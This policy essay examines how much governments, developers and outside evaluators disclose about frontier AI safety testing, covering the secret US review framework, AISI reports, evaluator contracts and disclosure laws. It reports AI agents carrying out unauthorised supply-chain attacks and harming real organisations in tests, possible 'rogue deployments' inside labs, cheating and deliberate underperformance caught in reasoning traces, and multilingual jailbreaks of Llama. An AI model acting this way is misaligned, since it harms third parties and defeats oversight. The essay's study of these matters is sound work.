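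The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a secret threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can for a federal standard. Foreign developers may not want to give their models to an American intelligence agency. The firm also expects that a voluntary process could become hard to refuse once most competitors take part. Some senators think the process is too weak. Josh Hawley wants mandatory reporting and monitoring, and Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

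The NSA also runs its own hacking operations, so it may want to keep using an ability that a developer would want to remove. If the agency withheld details from a developer, nobody outside the process could tell whether it did so to protect a source or to keep the ability for its own use.

The reasons for secrecy apply much more strongly to the test questions than to the threshold. The government could describe its threshold in general terms, as OpenAI does with its Critical threshold, and keep the exact cut-off secret. Developers would then have some idea of when to ask for a test, and outsiders could debate whether the threshold was too high or too low.

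## How US government test reports stopped being public in 2026

Before the classified process began, the US government published some of what it learned about frontier models. CAISI was a civilian centre, so it could share its findings with the public and other researchers. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes CAISI as the main government body that tested models before release and told the public what the models could do.

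### What CAISI used to publish

CAISI wrote some of its reports jointly with AISI, its British government counterpart. AISI's list of publications includes two from late 2024, which cover the institutes' tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1 before release.

A more recent joint report found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models, which run only on computers their developers control. A separate AISI study estimated this gap for two other downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

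If a hospital or bank reads that a closed model has a dangerous new skill, it can use findings like these to estimate how many months it has before attackers can download a model with a similar skill. An attacker learns from them roughly how good the free models are, which they could also find out by trying the models.

### The reported halt

President Trump signed the executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. The following week, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

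All of this came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, without confirming or denying the instruction.

The halt in publication is better documented than the reason for it. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press article from November, states as fact that the centre stopped publishing its research, and reports that in August Congress began asking why.

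AISI lists the Kimi K3 assessment among items from 23 July, about six weeks after the Journal's article, which seems inconsistent with a complete halt. Either the instruction had exceptions, or AISI was free to publish work it had done with CAISI. But the assessment was of a foreign model that did worse than American ones, so it is little evidence that CAISI could still have published an unwelcome finding about an American model.

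The Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control testing, not a CAISI report that had revealed too much. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and some were upset that a new group would do work CAISI was already doing. The security concern may still have been sincere, since Mythos and similar models had alarmed the administration, but the known evidence about the halt is mostly about control.

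### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order also called for a voluntary framework setting the terms on which developers submit models for government review. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were still waiting for details on the morning of 4 August.

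Officials briefed a group of companies that day and told them the government would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* attributes this to people familiar with the meeting, and adds that the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons. Reporters have learned of at least one provision, which states that nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

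The framework's text is secret, and the reviews conducted under it can be too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that it had taken place. The fact that a test took place is usually the safest part of an evaluation to disclose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. He called the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell from that what the reviewers found.

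This secrecy could also weaken the programme. Companies that weren't at the briefing have to decide whether to hand over an unreleased model without knowing the terms, and some in the industry expect them not to take part. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Small competitors have to guess at rules that large developers have read and can plan their releases around.

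### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It received no documents and sued four agencies on 1 September.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for giving anyone early access to a model. It expressly does not seek the classified benchmark or its thresholds. It also quotes an unnamed White House official who told reporters in August that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

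Protect Democracy argued that the records would soon lose their value, because each new model could pass through the review before outsiders had seen the rules. It compared the government's silence with the response to the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and METR had published detailed accounts of that incident within about six weeks. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and, by the end of the month, to release every record the law did not exempt and explain each omission in an index.

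The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on 15 September that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, learned little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussion.

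The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it based its account on the government's 30 October letter and the accompanying index, which Protect Democracy had posted online.

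| Withheld records | Pages | What the index reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | Its title, and its date of 31 July 2026 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | The government cites it as the record on its legal authority |
| 28 messages to AI companies | 46 | They name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release |

The earliest messages listed in the index date from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners for early access before they had finished the written rules.

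The government withheld the framework partly on national-security grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Someone may have classified the document afterwards, or the official may have meant only part of it. The government gave both commercial and national-security grounds for withholding the trusted partners' names, which it said came from confidential customer lists given to the National Cyber Director's office for national-security purposes. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

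### The renamed centre

On 29 September, Trump directed the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In the Associated Press article in La Nación, two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

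The centre also shows signs of weakness that don't depend on those two sources. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that working more closely with the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could be right, because a better-funded centre could run better tests and still publish nothing. If a centre that answers to the White House withholds a report, outsiders also have less reason to assume that a technical expert judged the report dangerous.

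Congress may soon push harder for information. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. Committees can demand documents that a non-profit can't get, but they sometimes read them in private.

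A bill introduced on 10 November would make government reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for a 30-day review before release, which the agency could extend by 30 days. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations for these models. Agencies normally publish their regulations, so a compulsory system might have more public rules than the current voluntary one.

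### Whether the security argument covers the rules

The US government is withholding three kinds of information, and an attacker would gain much more from some of it than from the rest.

| Kind of information | Examples | What an attacker could gain | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Conclusions and scores | Encouragement, and sometimes a narrower search | Defenders, customers, legislators |
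| Test content | Questions, answer keys, transcripts | Working methods, or clues to what intelligence agencies know | Developers, vetted evaluators |
| Rules | Which models the review covers, who decides, under what law | Very little, with two exceptions | Every developer, courts, the public |

The security argument for withholding test content is strong, but it is weaker for findings because it depends on how specific they are. Publishing a broad conclusion about a model usually helps defenders more than attackers, but publishing a detailed breakdown of its best attacks may not.

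The administration's stated reasons are mostly about test content. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House argues that some aspects of the process need to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information. *La Casa Blanca planea mantener en secreto su marco sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, also says the classified evaluation process partly explains the decision not to publish the full framework. Officials should remove any test questions the framework quotes, but that doesn't explain why they need to withhold all seven pages.

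Publishing two details of the rules could plausibly do harm. A developer who knew the exact cut-off could train a model to fall just short of it, and a list of trusted partners would show thieves which organisations hold a powerful hacking model that nobody else can get. An editor could remove both and still leave the public useful information that wouldn't help anyone break into a computer, such as which office decides, how long the decision takes, how officials choose partners and whether a company can appeal.

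Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* similarly proposes that officials keep the benchmarks classified but publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. A developer might try to stay just under the threshold, but officials could update it as models change.

A commentary in Semafor partly defends the administration, while conceding that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence. It argues that the government isn't hiding a real safety standard, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. According to the commentary, the process is really meant to give the government early notice of new abilities. Some of these could be valuable for attacking or defending computers, and the government would want to keep those private anyway.

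This is a reasonable argument for withholding some findings. It is a much weaker argument for withholding the rules, because publishing the framework would reveal little if it contains no real standard. Publishing it might even prevent a misunderstanding, since customers who hear that a model went through a government review may assume the government found it safe.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote to the White House asking for the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a "right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". This request is more about the law than about hazard. The government has identified one record about its legal authority, the draft order, and is withholding that too.

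The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security question. Brennan Center (2026) wrote in June that many questions remained about how the administration would regulate AI. In November its senior counsel Amos Toh told the Associated Press that the emphasis on executive discretion and secrecy was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If the framework covers only hacking, for example, other agencies and researchers need to know so they can test for other risks.

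Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, says that the administration has a record of setting companies against one another for favourable treatment. A rejected company can't show that officials treated it unfairly if it doesn't know what rule they applied to its competitor.

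The need for public rules is greater if companies can't safely refuse a review. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The June order states that it does not create a compulsory licence, but companies have reason to be cautious about refusing. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June that led to the worldwide suspension of two of the company's models within ninety minutes. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It had used its export powers, not the framework, which did not yet exist, but a developer deciding whether to decline a review would probably remember the episode.

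### What UK AISI continued to publish

The British government has similar reasons for secrecy, but UK AISI kept publishing its findings. UK AISI has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, AISI published its results and an outline of its method, but not the transcripts. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Publishing these numbers let outsiders check how much the result meant, which they could not have done if AISI had reported only that the model sometimes succeeded. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but if the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The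 improvement is more convincing because the newer version also solved a second simulation that the earlier one had failed.

AISI has published findings that are awkward for American developers too. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. According to The Next Web, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. A company planning to let Astra work unsupervised would want to know this, and an attacker couldn't learn how to carry out the attack from either number.

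AISI also disclosed a failure of its own. During a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report and then, on 23 October, an analysis of why Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, had pursued a supply-chain attack. An agency that wanted to protect its reputation could easily have withheld all this as a security matter.

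The British example is good evidence that a government can protect its test content and still publish conclusions and scores. It doesn't prove that publication is harmless. Nobody knows whether an attacker has learned something from AISI's reports, and a list of publications doesn't show which findings AISI withheld.

Americans can still learn about some American models from a British institute, as long as developers keep giving it access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the secret rules could also cut off one of the main public sources of findings.

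### The unpublished NIST exercise of 2024

US officials had reportedly withheld test results before 2026 for reasons unrelated to the danger of publishing them. In October 2024, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, ran a two-day exercise in Arlington, Virginia, with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. About 40 researchers tried to make AI systems misbehave, including Meta's Llama model and a program that generates video avatars. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups if a user asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

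NIST never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's reporting, several people familiar with the matter said officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that political opposition to diversity work was the reason. These accounts are anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under President Biden, so the problem may not be specific to one administration.

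NIST could have cut the methods that worked on Llama and published the rest. Those methods needed care because people had already downloaded Llama and Meta could not have repaired every copy before NIST published them. The participants had also found that some risk categories in NIST's own guidance were too vague to use, and publishing that criticism would have helped other testers without helping an attacker. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing and for revising the same guidance.

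## Proprietary details and the developer's power to redact

An outside evaluator that tests a frontier model properly will learn things that rival companies would like to know, and some of these are also evidence of how dangerous the model is. This overlap can lead to arguments and redactions, said a person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and developers, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

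### Details with commercial value

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training and compute (the computing power that goes into a model) as examples of commercially sensitive information. The table includes these and other details that often come up in safety reviews.

| Detail | What a reader needs it for | What a competitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and environments | To see whether training included dangerous material or rewarded cheating | Copy the choice of data, or train on the same tasks |
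| Compute | To judge how big a step the model is, and whether testers gave it enough computing power to show its abilities | Estimate the developer's costs and plan a similar training run |
| Architecture | To know whether older safety results still apply | Copy a design without paying for the experiments behind it |
| Raw reasoning traces | To tell whether the model cheated or scored low on purpose | Train a model to imitate them |
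| Internal tools | To know what the model can do with the software it will really use | Copy the engineering |
| Unreleased models | To learn about new abilities before the public meets them | Find out what is achievable and time a launch to match |

A training environment is a practice task with automatic scoring. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, and the habit can persist after training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators test a random sample of environments to see whether a model can game them. Sampling also limits the developer's commercial risk, since this kind of data is valuable mainly in bulk.

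Investigating an incident may require much more access. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR argued that investigators should be able to search the training data for similar incidents and count them, according to The Decoder. For a deeper investigation, METR suggested removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The developer would have to give outsiders access to its training data, but the public report might need only the number of similar incidents and how the model's behaviour changed.

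Evaluators can also publish a conclusion about a model's architecture without describing the architecture. In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models, partly because it had no "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". (Affordances are what a model has the tools and permission to do.) Readers can see from this why METR thought its earlier findings still applied, and rivals learn almost nothing, but readers have to trust METR about what counts as risk-critical.

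Hiding a model's architecture from an evaluator is harder than leaving it out of a report. Charnock and colleagues point out that some tests use log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each word. An evaluator with enough of these can work out undisclosed details of the model's size and design.

Even the existence of an unreleased model can be secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

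### How reasoning traces can train a rival

Raw reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are among the most useful evidence an evaluator can have because they can reveal behavior that a score alone cannot, such as cheating or deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately.

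Traces are also good training material, because one model can learn from another's output, a process called distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants measures against unauthorised distillation of frontier models.

In the simplest version, a rival collects problems along with the traces another company's model wrote while solving them. It then trains its own model to predict each trace one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, added up over all the traces:

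L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t in the trace, and p is the probability that the rival's model assigns to that token given everything before it. If the model gives the right token a probability of 10%, that token adds about 2.3 to the total, which falls to 0.7 if training raises the probability to 50%. After enough examples, the model tends to write similar reasoning on new problems too.

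A rival's model learns much less from final answers alone than from answers with their reasoning traces. If the answer to a hard problem is 5 tokens long and the trace is 20,000, including the trace gives the model 20,005 tokens to learn from instead of 5. The trace also shows how to divide up the problem, when to abandon an approach and how to check the result. The first developer may have paid for a huge number of failed attempts before its model learned to do this, but a rival with the traces only has to pay for training its model to imitate the successes.

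How much a developer risks therefore depends on how much it releases. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had to agree with OpenAI on what to release when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their private report to OpenAI had over 100 extracts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to thirty "for IP [intellectual property] reasons". The investigators paraphrased other extracts.

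Thirty extracts, or even a hundred, would be of little use for training a frontier model. OpenAI may have had a different worry, such as an extract revealing something about how it trains its models, but the stated reason is too short for readers to tell. Paraphrasing makes imitation harder because it removes the exact tokens. It also weakens the evidence, because readers can't check the investigators' interpretation of the reasoning against the original. Wijk and colleagues partly deal with this by putting brackets around passages whose meaning they were unsure of.

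### How a contract decides what gets published

An evaluator normally signs a contract before seeing anything confidential. The contract specifies what information is confidential, who can read a draft of the report, and what happens if the two sides disagree about the draft. If the text needs the developer's approval, the developer can win any disagreement by withholding it.

Even a contract that doesn't mention conclusions can let a developer block their publication. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learned during the work, the developer can block most of what the evaluator would want to report.

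METR has published under quite different terms, and its reports also differ in what they tell readers about omissions.

| METR report | Who controlled the text | What readers learn about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed and approved it | A note that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR, with no need for the four developers' approval | A notice that some supporting context is missing, but not where each omission is |
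| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work | A statement on whether important cuts went unmentioned, and notes beside particular cuts |

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, gave the fullest account of the GPT-5 omissions in an online comment. He listed details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He repeated that the omissions had not affected the conclusions. He also thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public document that METR had not intended as formal oversight.

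Sato's list includes some of the most important evidence. OpenAI's answers to the checklist had made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, and the traces had helped it rule out deliberate underperformance. METR's conclusions could stay the same after the cuts because it had already seen this evidence, but readers who hadn't seen it had less reason than METR to believe those conclusions.

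METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR had much more freedom with the Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This finding is unflattering to all four companies, and if each had held a veto, any one of them could have blocked the report.

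But even though METR had the right to publish, readers of the Frontier Risk Report can't always tell whether a passage seems thin because METR had little evidence or because it left some out.

In the Hugging Face report, by contrast, OpenAI had wide power to redact, but readers can often see where it used that power. Wijk and colleagues mark paraphrased reasoning with curly brackets. Where they describe the length of the transcripts, they note that OpenAI removed a quantitative detail. One agent had chosen a name for itself, and part of the name appears as "[big]" because OpenAI considered the original proprietary. A materiality statement at the top of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

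So the right to publish and the duty to mark omissions are separate terms, and an evaluator should ask for both.

Besides influencing what was redacted from the Hugging Face report, OpenAI gave feedback that led the investigators to change some of its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they admit, with unusual candour, that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter, because the brackets mark only redactions.

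### Four ways to disclose a review

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published after these METR reports, discusses reviews by embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. It sets out four options for telling the public about a review. In all four, the developer privately receives the full findings.

The most secretive option is to tell the public nothing, not even that a review took place. This protects trade secrets and spares the developer embarrassment, so developers may be more willing to accept it. The review can still lead to improvements inside the company, but the developer faces no outside pressure to make them.

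Evaluators can publish only a statement that the review took place, with its purpose and dates. That statement could be identical whether the company had serious problems or none.

A summary report includes the main findings, the access evaluators had, the limits of their work and their recommendations. It leaves out most of the evidence, which makes it quicker to check for secrets, but the developer and the evaluators can still disagree about what to include. For example, a developer might want to leave out a near-miss because nobody was hurt, even if it exposed an important weakness.

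A detailed report includes the methods, the evidence for each finding and the questions that remain open. It can also explain the contract and how it constrained the evaluators. Readers can separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, and other developers can learn from the work. The extra detail takes longer to review and gives the developer more to redact. *Embedded Assessments* recommends detailed reports, with a new one at least every quarter.

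### Redaction rights, editorial control and exit clauses

*Embedded Assessments* pairs detailed reports with a narrow right to redact. The developer gets a limited time to read the draft, correct factual errors and ask for the removal of sensitive information. The evaluator still decides what the report concludes and how to word it. It can also state whether the redactions matter to its conclusions, and the two sides can publish any disagreement they fail to resolve.

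The time limit matters because a developer with no deadline could delay an unwelcome report until it had released its next model, when few people would care about the old one.

An exit clause lets the developer block publication of all the findings, though the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. *Embedded Assessments* presents the clause as a possible way to persuade reluctant companies to take part, but warns that it lets a developer reduce a full report to a bare statement.

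Exit clauses can also make the published reports unrepresentative. In an invented example, evaluators complete 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 50. Developers block 40 of those, along with 5 favourable reviews because they contain real trade secrets. Of the 55 reports the public sees, only 10 (18%) describe a serious problem, although the true rate is 50%. A customer who has never heard of the clause will think the industry is much safer than it is. Evaluators had found a serious problem in 40 of the 45 blocked reviews (89%), so a customer who understands the clause should treat a blocked review as evidence of a problem, which is unfair to the five developers with a real secret.

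### Amodei's grounds for redaction

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whether or not other companies did the same. He also admitted a limit of the company's own reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

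Under his proposal, evaluators publish without Anthropic's editorial control. According to *Embedded Assessments*, the company could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes his condition that the company can't redact findings just because they are unfavourable.

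Three of the grounds are fairly clear. An unfixed vulnerability in the company's network is security-sensitive, its lawyers' advice is likely to be privileged, and a customer's files are confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" is much looser. A finding that a model often deceives its users would hurt sales, so a company could call it commercially sensitive on that basis alone. This ground makes sense only if it covers harm from competitors using the information and excludes harm from customers reacting to it.

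Redaction is harder to judge when an unfavourable finding also contains a secret. Suppose evaluators discover that a model learned to cheat because a new training method rewarded cheating. Describing the method could help a rival, so the developer could fairly remove the description and leave in the finding that training had rewarded cheating. If it removed the whole passage, it would be using a valid reason for redacting the method to delete the unfavourable finding as well.

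One way to test a proposed redaction is to ask whether the developer would still make it if the result were good. A company that publishes a safeguard's success rate when it is 99% can't easily claim that the rate is a trade secret when it is 60%.

### What companies have agreed to since

The public promises came before the contracts. Two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text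 of reports, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, describes three levels of evaluator. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level.

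Anthropic has given up the right to block METR from publishing. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, including customer data, information covered by attorney–client privilege and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, so Anthropic risks public criticism if its reason is weak. These terms are considerably better than those for the Hugging Face report, where the investigators had to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each redaction.

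OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

### Theft, lawsuits and willingness to take part

Developers have reason to fear losing trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A researcher who has seen how one company solved a problem can't forget the solution when a competitor describes the same problem.

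This argument is mostly about access, though, and only partly about publication. An evaluator's employee who wanted to sell a secret would have no reason to put it in a public report. Temporary accounts, file access logs, and reading rooms that documents can't leave all reduce the risk of theft without giving the developer any control over the report. *Embedded Assessments* also suggests a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer or a competitor. A narrow right to redact is enough to catch secrets that end up in a draft by accident.

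Some protections against theft would make the reviews worse. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. An employee may be less frank with an evaluator if a colleague is listening. The ban would also make it harder for one team to compare companies, which was a strength of the Frontier Risk Report.

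Developers worry that sharing a document can make it easier for others to obtain through legal demands. *Embedded Assessments* warns that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company has given them to an outsider. The contract can require the evaluator to tell the developer about a legal demand, where the law allows it, and to ask a court to keep the material confidential. But a company shouldn't be able to cut a finding just because somebody might sue over it. The most serious findings are the most likely to lead to lawsuits, so this would let companies remove what the public most needs to know.

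The developers' best argument for the power to redact is that these reviews are still largely voluntary, so developers could refuse to take part without it. For the Hugging Face investigation, the original plan was two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days, and supplied a broader set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Even with redactions, a report based on over a thousand transcripts is much more useful than one by people who saw none, and OpenAI might never have let the investigators in under a contract that put stricter limits on what it could redact.

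It is less clear that developers need a veto to cooperate. Four took part in the Frontier Risk Report without one, and Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR. These cases aren't conclusive, because a company in the middle of an embarrassing incident has more to lose than one in a planned exercise. But they suggest that an exit clause should be a temporary concession for a first review or an unusually sensitive one.

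Developers have power over evaluators even without a veto, which gives evaluators a further reason to want firm publication rights. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them and can decline to invite a critic back. Wijk and colleagues also relied on OpenAI for about $400,000 of free credits to run their analysis. Even a contract that protects the text of one report can't guarantee that the evaluator will get to write another.

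In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of AI legislation. If the law required developers to accept reviews, they could no longer make a veto a condition of taking part, and an exit clause would lose its main justification.

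## What the law allows developers and agencies to withhold

A contract controls what an evaluator may publish about a model, but the law sets a minimum for what the developer must publish, whether or not an evaluator takes part. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require frontier developers to report on their safety work, and all four let developers withhold some of that information from the public.

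The three state laws follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's law, SB 53, is already in force (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begin in 2028.

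The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how a company can meet them.

| Question | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises risk assessments and their results | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted copy of a yearly audit | A summary of training content; under the Code, a summary of the safety report where systemic risk makes it necessary |
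| On what grounds can it redact? | Trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Under the Code, to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Must it explain redactions? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Same as California | Same as California | The Code has no such rule for the public summary |
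| Who receives the full version? | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | Same as California | The auditor | The AI Office |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the state laws leave out of public reports

The required summaries cover only "catastrophic risk". All three states define this as a risk that the model will contribute to a single incident, of a listed kind, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Hacking counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer that finds its model makes human hackers much more effective may therefore have no duty to publish that finding, although its own framework might still require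 it to.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model that a company uses only internally, or one it has shared with outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. METR's Frontier Risk Report concerned risk from internal use, so the change removed an important subject from the public reports.

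Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Public-records laws don't apply to these reports. California will publish an annual summary starting in 2027, but the summary has to combine the incidents and leave out names.

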